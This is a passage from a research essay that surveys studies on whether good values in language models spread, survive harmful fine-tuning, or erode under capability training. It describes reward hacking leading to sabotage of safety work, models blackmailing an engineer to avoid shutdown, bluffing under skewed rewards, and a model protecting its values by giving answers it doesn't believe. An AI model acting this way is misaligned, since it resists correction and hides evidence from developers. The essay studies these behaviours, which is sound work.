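These conversations replaced 5% of the data in otherwise normal reinforcement learning, and a comparison model had the same amount of training on normal data alone. The new model outperformed the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit that other researchers or teams had built separately, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three losses were statistically significant. The new model's scores in science and programming also rose.

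The most informative version used only conversations about health. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points over all 19. One test consists of programming tasks that cannot be completed honestly. The score on that test, where higher means less cheating, rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though none of the added conversations concerned code. On the general misalignment test derived from Betley's work, the gain was only 3.7 points and could easily have been chance. A model trained without any health or science conversations improved on the health tests, so traits also spread in the other direction.

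Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether the conversations alone caused the improvement. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. So the improvement came from something about the rewarded behaviour, not from familiarity with difficult situations.

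More frequent refusals explain part of the gain. On the alignment tests, the new model refused 23.9% of the time and the comparison model 13.2%. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the tests measured the traits in the training data, and the average gain on the other 13 was only about 0.06. On a test of scheming against developers, the gain was 0.002. Refusing can be the right response in such a test, so this doesn't mean the improvement was fake, but the traits spread less to the behaviours that most concern people who worry about AI.

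### Harmful fine-tuning after good training

The same study then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
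| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but in the one with good traits the bad behavior stayed mostly within medicine. Of the three characters, it came to resemble the strange one who is bad in one area and decent elsewhere. Perhaps the earlier training had made the decent character so probable that bad medical advice could no longer displace it.

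Jagadeesh and colleagues point out a serious limitation, which is that the model in the first column had no reinforcement learning, whereas the comparison model elsewhere in the study had as much as the new model. Long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code might have made the model just as resistant without any training in good traits. Dubiński's results suggest another check, because the tests outside health may have lacked the cues that bring out hidden misalignment. Asking questions about money or politics in the form of medical consultations would show whether the damage is limited to medical topics or appears wherever medical language is used.

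The researchers also tried to corrupt the model with instructions alone, telling it to play a doctor who gives bad advice. The average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the comparison model, and from 0.455 to about 0.336 for the model with good traits. In this test the comparison model had the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the result is better evidence that the good traits themselves made a difference. Instructions to play a careful doctor helped both models about equally, so the model with good traits had not simply stopped following instructions about its character.

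### Models that are good in one way and not another

If good behaviour came from a single underlying character, a model that did well on one test of alignment should do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues ranked 13 OpenAI models on each of 33 such tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Chance alone would give between −0.019 and 0.029, so there is some common factor, but a model's rank on one test is a very weak guide to its rank on another. Adjusting for general ability lowered the average to 0.063.

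The weak correlation is compatible with the broad gains from training. Running improves almost anyone's heart, mood and sleep, but among people who already exercise, the person with the healthiest heart may not sleep best. Each of the 13 models came from a developer that was already training it to behave well, and each had its own mixture of training data, so the differences between them may largely come from quirks of those mixtures. Still, the weak correlation is a reason not to think of alignment as a single quantity that a developer can increase, and not to infer from a model's honesty that it won't cheat.

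The Deep Value Benchmark reports a more pessimistic result. Nine models followed a user's value over a surface feature only 30% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that learned to match the specialty would keep recommending family doctors, whether or not they explained the options.

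The failure rate varied by value. When the user's value was respect for tradition, the models followed it 51% of the time. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same families, which is some evidence against premise 4. Yet when Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values the options embodied, the models could match values to options accurately. They had the concepts but did not identify a concept as the link between the examples. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

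### The same lessons, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied the same kind of ambiguity in training itself. They fine-tuned two copies of a Llama base model on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. Before this fine-tuning, one copy was trained on invented documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

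The cheese examples alone didn't determine which value the model would learn. In the toy harm detector, the choice of harmless examples determined whether it learned harm or chemistry, and here the model's earlier reading had a similar effect. This is good evidence for premise 3, because a few preferences about food spread to politics once the model connected them to a broader value. It also shows that a developer can conclude little from a model's perfect behavior on its training examples, since both copies liked cream cheese but learned different values.

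Li and colleagues used the same method on a more serious problem. In their tests, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The training documents explained, among other things, why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The later fine-tuning contained only simple conversations. The documents and fine-tuning together reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced them only to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, this second method did as well as the first in one of the models.

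The reasons in the documents mattered as well as the rules. A model given only a list of rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. The first Qwen model did this in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 2% when the document also explained the values behind the rules, and to 12% when a document of equal length gave more detailed rules instead. Both explanations and detailed rules helped reduce harmful behaviour overall.

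### Predicting where a value will spread

If traits spread through shared representations, it should be possible to predict where they will go. *May research note* describes an attempt with nine rules for assistants, including rules against white lies, stereotypes and exploiting users' psychological weaknesses. The experiment trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-weight model on each rule, using pairs of better and worse answers, and tested every copy on all nine. The effect of training on rule $i$ upon obedience to rule $j$ is

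$$M_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - a_{0j}}{1 - a_{0j}},$$

where $a_{0j}$ is how often the original model puts rule $j$ first when it conflicts with something else, and $a_{ij}$ is how often the trained copy does. If a model tells no white lies in 40% of such cases, and training it against stereotypes raises this to 70%, then $M_{ij} = (0.7 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.5$. Training on one rule has closed half the gap on another.

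The prediction came from persona vectors, directions that separate a model's activations when it follows a value from its activations when it violates that value. The more alike two directions were, the more training on one value tended to strengthen the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.32. Similarity in the rules' wording was a worse predictor. Results from repeating the experiment on a different model predicted the original results with a correlation of about 0.63, which is a realistic ceiling for such predictions. The directions therefore capture some of what determines how values spread, but much remains unexplained, and nine rules give only 72 pairs to predict.

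Other work suggests that the spread depends partly on the situation and on how well the model knows the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations for a question before fine-tuning help predict how badly it answers that question afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in artificial data, misalignment spread furthest from tasks that the aligned model had learned well.

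### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. OpenAI's experiment measured what happens to one model when its training changes, the correlation of 0.107 comes from comparing finished models with one another, and the Deep Value Benchmark tests whether a model can guess what a stranger wants. Only the first directly tests whether trained values spread, and its result is the most favourable to the claim that they do. The benchmark's examples also fit the value and the surface feature equally well.

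Training data are seldom so perfectly ambiguous, and the successful experiments included something that resolved the ambiguity. Li and colleagues used documents. Jagadeesh and colleagues used many traits in varied conversations and a reward that tracked good behaviour closely, so that no single style of answer would always earn it. Their health-only model also learned several traits, though in only one domain. Variety has a similar effect on bad traits. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains, it caused more broad misalignment than the sum of the separate effects. This explanation seems better to me than the idea that good traits are simply harder to spread than bad ones.

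The kind of training may matter too. Reinforcement learning may fix a character more firmly, but that character need not be good, since Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce broad misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, that a few steps of fine-tuning can bring one out shallowly, and that longer reinforcement learning can entrench it. Tice's artificial documents about well-behaved AI fit this suggestion, since they improved the model's choices in unfamiliar situations but did not protect it against emergent misalignment.

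The difference could equally come from the amount of training. Nobody has yet trained one model on a few thousand demonstrations of good character, a second on a longer course of demonstrations, and a third on an equally long course of reinforcement learning, then given all three the same bad medical advice. The fall of 0.08 instead of 0.36 shows that a model can keep behaving well under an attack that would once have changed its whole character, but it doesn't show which part of the training made the difference.

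Even a trait that spreads widely may not spread reliably enough. Evans points out that developers want a very specific character, honest and kind but also responsive to users in many situations, and that almost any departure from it counts as misalignment. With a billion users, a fault that appears once in a thousand conversations would affect a great many people.

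## Whether capability training erodes values as fine-tuning erodes refusals

The fine-tuning experiments mostly show what happens when someone trains a model against its own refusals. Harmless data can weaken refusals too, but by less. The optimists' claim is about a model that becomes more capable while nobody is trying to remove its values. Values that are easy to remove deliberately may still last under those conditions. To apply the experiments to such a model, pessimists have to assume that capability training, or the model's own learning, changes values as easily as fine-tuning changes refusals.

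The premise that capability training erodes values as quickly as fine-tuning erodes refusals is demanding, because a fine-tuning attack on refusals may need only a few weight updates. Slower erosion of values wouldn't satisfy the premise, but it could still do a lot of damage over a long course of training.

### Why skills might recover better than values

The basic reason for the premise is that bad predictions expose a false belief but not a wrong preference. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, who wrote in 2022 that reality "hits back" when a belief is wrong.

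During training, almost any task rewards some general skill, even a task the developer has set up badly. If a model practices booking flights on a website that loses every third booking, it may learn to check its work and try again, which is useful nearly everywhere. Mistakes do more harm in training meant to teach values. If raters prefer answers that flatter them, the model learns flattery, and more of the same training won't make it sincere. Some good habits also reduce reward directly. For example, an agent that stops to ask permission finishes fewer tasks before the time limit than one that guesses.

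The difference continues after training. If a model misremembers a bolt's size, it will find that its parts don't fit, which gives it a reason to look for the mistake whatever it is building. But a model that likes to flatter people can notice this about itself and see nothing to fix.

Optimists can reply that values sometimes correct each other. If the model also cares about honesty, it has a reason to stop flattering, much as a father who believes in fairness may try to change when he notices he is harsher with his younger son. This works only if the better value is already strong enough to override the worse one.

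A more serious problem is that the argument shows only that nothing repairs values automatically, not that anything damages them. The connecting premise holds only if something changes the values developers instilled, and whether capability training does this depends on what it rewards.

### When a reward for success changes behaviour

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out a condition for this. They treat a model as having several ways of handling a task, each with its own success rate $g$. Reinforcement learning with a penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the original model multiplies the frequency of each way by

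$$w = e^{g/\beta}$$

and then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1. If $s$ is the chance that a given way of handling the task is safe, their proof implies that average safety changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathrm{E}[w]}.$$

The numerator is the covariance, which is positive if the safe ways tend to be the successful ones, negative if the unsafe ways are, and zero if safety and success are unrelated. In the last case, training makes the model more successful without changing its safety.

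For example, suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass a test. It tries to fix the program in 90% of attempts, and this works half the time. In the other 10%, it tampers with the test. If we set $\beta$ so that $w = 9$ for certain success, then $w = 3$ for a success rate of one half and $w = 1$ for certain failure. The result depends on how often tampering works.

| Tampering passes the test | Share of honest attempts before training | After training |
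|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 96% |
| Half the time | 90% | 90% |
| Always | 90% | 75% |

All three rows involve training for skill, but the training makes the agent more honest in the first and less honest in the last. So capability training can erode values, but it doesn't always.

The calculation treats the model's behaviour on each prompt as separately adjustable, but a real network uses the same weights for everything, so what it learns from one task can change how it handles another. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of this. Zero covariance on mathematics problems therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained on them will keep refusing to help with fraud.

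### Refusals before and after reasoning training

Cho and colleagues also compared models before and after training that improves reasoning. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and rose by about 25 points after training on written demonstrations of reasoning.

Several of the starting models were base models with few safeguards to lose, so the first figure is less reassuring than it looks. One of them, a mathematics model, gave harmful answers to 63% of the 1,000 requests in the largest test before reinforcement learning, and to 38% or 53% afterwards, depending on the version. The most useful comparison is between versions of one chat model with 32 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on the largest test and the simple average over all five tests.

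| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Largest test | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| Demonstrations (OpenThinker) | 27.5 | 21.2 |
| Demonstrations (s1.1) | 50.3 | 34.9 |

Reinforcement learning weakened refusals somewhat on the largest test and hardly at all on average. Qi's fine-tuning attack removed most of Llama 2's refusals in six updates. In this comparison, capability training clearly eroded refusals less readily than the attack did. But the researchers used a short run on school and competition mathematics, and they stopped it early. Developers now train models for much longer, on tasks with far more opportunities to misbehave.

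Training on demonstrations may do more damage than reinforcement learning because the model has to imitate text it would not have written, while reinforcement learning selects from what it already does. The damage varies by model and dataset. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training Qwen chat models on 10,000 harmless examples of step-by-step reasoning. Harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-weight model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-weight model, while reasoning scores stayed roughly the same. This combination of more harmful answers and stable reasoning did not appear in two runs on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, in a Gemma model, in a Ministral model or with a different mathematics dataset. In some of these cases the model's reasoning got worse, so not all of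 them are examples of safe improvement.

In the two affected models, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy after the training. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. About three quarters of the answers to harmful requests were still not harmful, so Zhu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it. Still, the pattern resembles what Zhao found after deliberate attacks, when models still represented harm but that representation had less effect on their behaviour.

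They also offer an explanation. In both models, the direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning points slightly away from the direction that separates refusing from complying, with an average cosine of about −0.13. Better reasoning would then come with a small push toward compliance. The 7-billion-weight model did move this way in the layers they thought most relevant to refusal. In the smaller model, some of these layers moved toward refusal and others moved away, nearly cancelling out, so the explanation fits that model poorly. Penalizing movement along the refusal direction during training restored safety in both models without lowering their reasoning scores, which suggests that better reasoning did not require the loss of safety.

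*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a different route to the same result. After harmless reasoning training, models sometimes argued themselves into helping with a harmful request, partly by coming to see it as less harmful than they had at first as they reasoned. Including a small amount of safety-related reasoning in the training data largely prevented this.

### Honesty when only some answers pay

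Refusals are a narrow test of values. Reasoning training affects honesty more directly than it affects refusals, because it rewards answers. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on unsolvable problems, for example ones missing a necessary number. Every prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. After ordinary training, the models gave that answer at most 2% of the time on the study's own set of unsolvable problems, and otherwise made up an answer.

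The reward explains this, because on a solvable problem a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earned 0, while a lucky guess earned 1. Guessing was therefore never worse than admitting ignorance and sometimes better. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. After this change, three of the four models admitted ignorance on 73–90% of the unsolvable test problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly changed. The habit also spread beyond mathematics. On unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, the same three models' rate of admitting ignorance rose from 1–9% to 70–99%. They lost a few points of accuracy on most of the ordinary mathematics tests.

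The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain from answering. The studies it covers have conflicting results on whether full post-training, which uses demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning, prevents the increase in invented answers.

In a later study, *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured how large the reward for an honest answer has to be. They asked small models whether a Python function contained a bug. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the function fail, and a program then checked the input. The answer "correct" was rewarded without a check, so a model that bluffed by calling a buggy function "correct" was always rewarded.

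Let $b$ be the reward for "correct", $r$ the reward for a confirmed bug and $p$ the chance that the model's attempt to demonstrate the bug succeeds. An honest attempt then earns $pr$ on average, compared with $b$ for the bluff. If $p$ is 0.7 and both rewards are 1, the model does better by bluffing. If a confirmed bug pays 2, honesty earns 1.4 and wins. Functions that really are correct complicate this, because training on them also makes the model readier to say "correct" about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov's condition for a training step to increase honesty is approximately

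$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1 + \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the relative strength of this extra pull. It starts large and shrinks as the model settles on its answers for the correct functions.

They tested the prediction on code, on logic puzzles with the same structure, and on school mathematics with a reward for "I don't know". Most runs with $pr/b$ below 1 ended in habitual bluffing. No run above 1 did, although some runs just above 1 went through a dishonest phase first. Rewarding honesty too much also caused errors. When $pr/b$ was 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

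Just below the threshold, a model that gets better at demonstrating bugs raises $p$, so honesty can become the better-rewarded strategy before bluffing takes over. In four runs of the logic task where $pr/b$ started at 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Control runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same probability as at the start, so improving brought no benefit. All of them collapsed into bluffing. Growing skill helped honesty here, contrary to the connecting premise.

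But this honesty depended on the rewards, and the same starting model became dishonest when they favored dishonesty. In one of the logic tasks, a probe fitted before the training could still read the truth from models that had learned to bluff, so they still represented the right answer but gave the one that was rewarded. The shared-representation argument needs a model that stays honest even when dishonesty is rewarded, and these small models had no training designed to make them do that.

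Reasoning before answering can make a model more honest in the moment, even if the training that improved its reasoning also taught it to guess. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) finds that models choose the honest option in dilemmas more often when they reason first. Starting to deliberate was often enough to change the answer, and for Gemini 3 Flash the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

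### When learning to cheat changes other values

In the studies of honesty, a badly designed reward damaged the behaviour it targeted. A flawed reward can also affect behaviour outside the task being rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored to get a reward. The researchers gave models documents describing such tricks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the tricks worked. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage work on AI safety.

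This is the best evidence for the connecting premise. Training rewarded the models only for succeeding at the tasks, not for sabotage. The persona account of emergent misalignment explains why cheating led to other misconduct, since someone who cheats at every opportunity is more likely than most people to be untrustworthy in general. However, the researchers chose tasks the models could cheat on and told them how to do it. The experiment shows that ordinary-looking training can damage values broadly, but not how often this happens when developers are trying to close the loopholes.

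A simple change to the training instructions can also reduce the damage. Wichers and colleagues found in 2025 that if the instructions during training ask a model to misbehave, it misbehaves less once those instructions are removed. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a similar method to reduce the wider misalignment that results from cheating. Cheating on request is weak evidence of bad character, just as writing insecure code for a security class is. So the damage to other values depends on both how much the assistant cheats and what the cheating implies about it. Some hidden effects may remain, as they did with the classroom code.

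### Mixing good behaviour into capability training

Developers can train values while they train for skill. OpenAI's training in good traits improved behaviour on most tests without reducing any measured skill. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that overall scores on tests of the same traits also rose across the company's released models, from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If capability training eroded values as readily as fine-tuning erodes refusals, the more capable models should have scored worse, unless something else strongly offset the erosion.

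Capability training may well have eroded some values. OpenAI also trains its models to behave well, so the rising scores reflect both any damage from capability training and any repairs from alignment training. Openness to correction and transparency about their own thinking remained relative weaknesses, and people would rely on these traits most if the other values went wrong. A model might also score well because it recognises a test. To check this, the researchers looked at 16 tests that use data from real traffic. The model trained on good traits beat its comparison model on 14 of them, but its average lead was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests.

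Anthropic has looked more directly for damage from capability training. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether capability training had caused this by generalizing badly, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat conversations without tools, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. For instance, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this account, capability training didn't erode the model's good values in the new setting, because they had never properly generalized to it.

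A small amount of well-chosen data filled much of the gap. The best dataset contained conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of it reduced misbehaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether such gains last. They trained some versions of a small Claude model on documents about the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and then gave every version reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their lead, and alignment continued to improve. The reinforcement learning used tasks that target harmlessness, however, so the result doesn't directly refute the connecting premise. A long course of programming tasks might have had a different effect. Anthropic's released models are better evidence on that point, since Claude Opus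 4.5 never blackmailed anyone or committed sabotage in these scenarios after all of its training. But the scenarios cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour.

They also warn that the tasks developers use to train capabilities are multiplying and changing quickly, and that safety data that was good enough for earlier models may not keep up. They say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. For mixing in good data to work, developers have to keep doing it and know which situations to cover.

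### New situations that a model makes for itself

Maintenance becomes harder if a model learns on its own. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes points out that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. They generate ideas, judge which ones make sense and build on those. In early 2025, Byrnes thought that public AI models could not yet do all three to any significant degree without people. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but his argument concerns what happens once a system can do this in every field and indefinitely.

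Such a system would keep putting itself in situations its training didn't cover, because each discovery gives it new options. Byrnes retells Soares's comparison with evolution as a story about a designer called Ev. She wants the first humans to leave many descendants, and she gives them a taste for sugar and a drive to explore. When she returns after 100,000 years, humans have ice cream and video games, and some take drugs to weaken the appetites she gave them.

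The original drives did not erode in this story. People still like sugar, but the drive leads to different behaviour in a world that contains ice cream. Byrnes's objection is therefore separate from the connecting premise. A model's values could survive all its learning unchanged and still lead to results that nobody wanted. That would be a failure of premise 3, that behaviour extends as far as the concept governing it.

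The shared-representation argument is a partial answer. Ev's humans had no concept of leaving descendants when she designed them, so they had no such concept to apply to ice cream. A language model does have concepts such as honesty and theft, and these can be extended to new inventions. People easily applied the idea of theft to bank accounts but have disagreed more about copying music. New situations often leave a choice about how to extend a concept, and experience doesn't show which choice is right the way it shows whether a bridge will stand.

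Byrnes considers several other replies. People could stay involved at every step and clarify what they want as new options appear, but he expects developers to build systems that work without such help. A good motive might also persist while the system learns, as when an AI thinks creatively about folding proteins without ever rethinking why it does so. He regards this as neither safe by default nor hopeless. Developers could also do better than Ev, who went away for 100,000 years, by making the goal explicit and watching what happens. He thinks this might work but leans toward pessimism, because the goal would have to survive many rounds of new ideas.

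A commenter on the essay adds that models get a far more detailed specification than Ev's humans did, and that capabilities have grown gradually enough for developers to fix problems between generations. Byrnes answers that the gradual progress has come from people building better models, whereas humans made their leap with roughly the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. He thinks observing models that don't yet learn in the open-ended way humans did can't settle the question. If he's right, the measurements of reasoning training bear only on the half of the connecting premise about capability training, not the half about a model's own learning.

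### Models that consider their own training

A model that understands training might also resist being changed by it. It might think one answer is right but expect training to reward another. It could then reason that training will change it if it gives the answer it believes, but will leave its honesty alone if it gives the rewarded one. Models have reasoned similarly about being shut down. In the scenarios Kutasov and colleagues studied, models that chose blackmail often argued that a shutdown would stop them from pursuing their main goal.

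If a model reliably protected its values from training, that would count strongly against the connecting premise. It would also be evidence of integration, because the values would be guiding the model's plans about its own future. For example, if the agent with the noisy dog next door gives weight to harm and foresees that training will set that weight to zero, it can also foresee that its successor will poison dogs. That harm gives it a reason not to let the training succeed.

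Protection of this kind would preserve whatever values the model had at the time. An agent that enjoyed flattering people could use the same reasoning to keep doing so. The protection also might not work. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, so if a model tries to protect its honesty by giving answers it doesn't believe, training reinforces the habit of giving such answers.

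It would also make mistakes harder to find. Developers learn about a model's values partly from how it behaves in training. If a model behaves as they expect in order to avoid being changed, it hides the evidence they would need to correct it.
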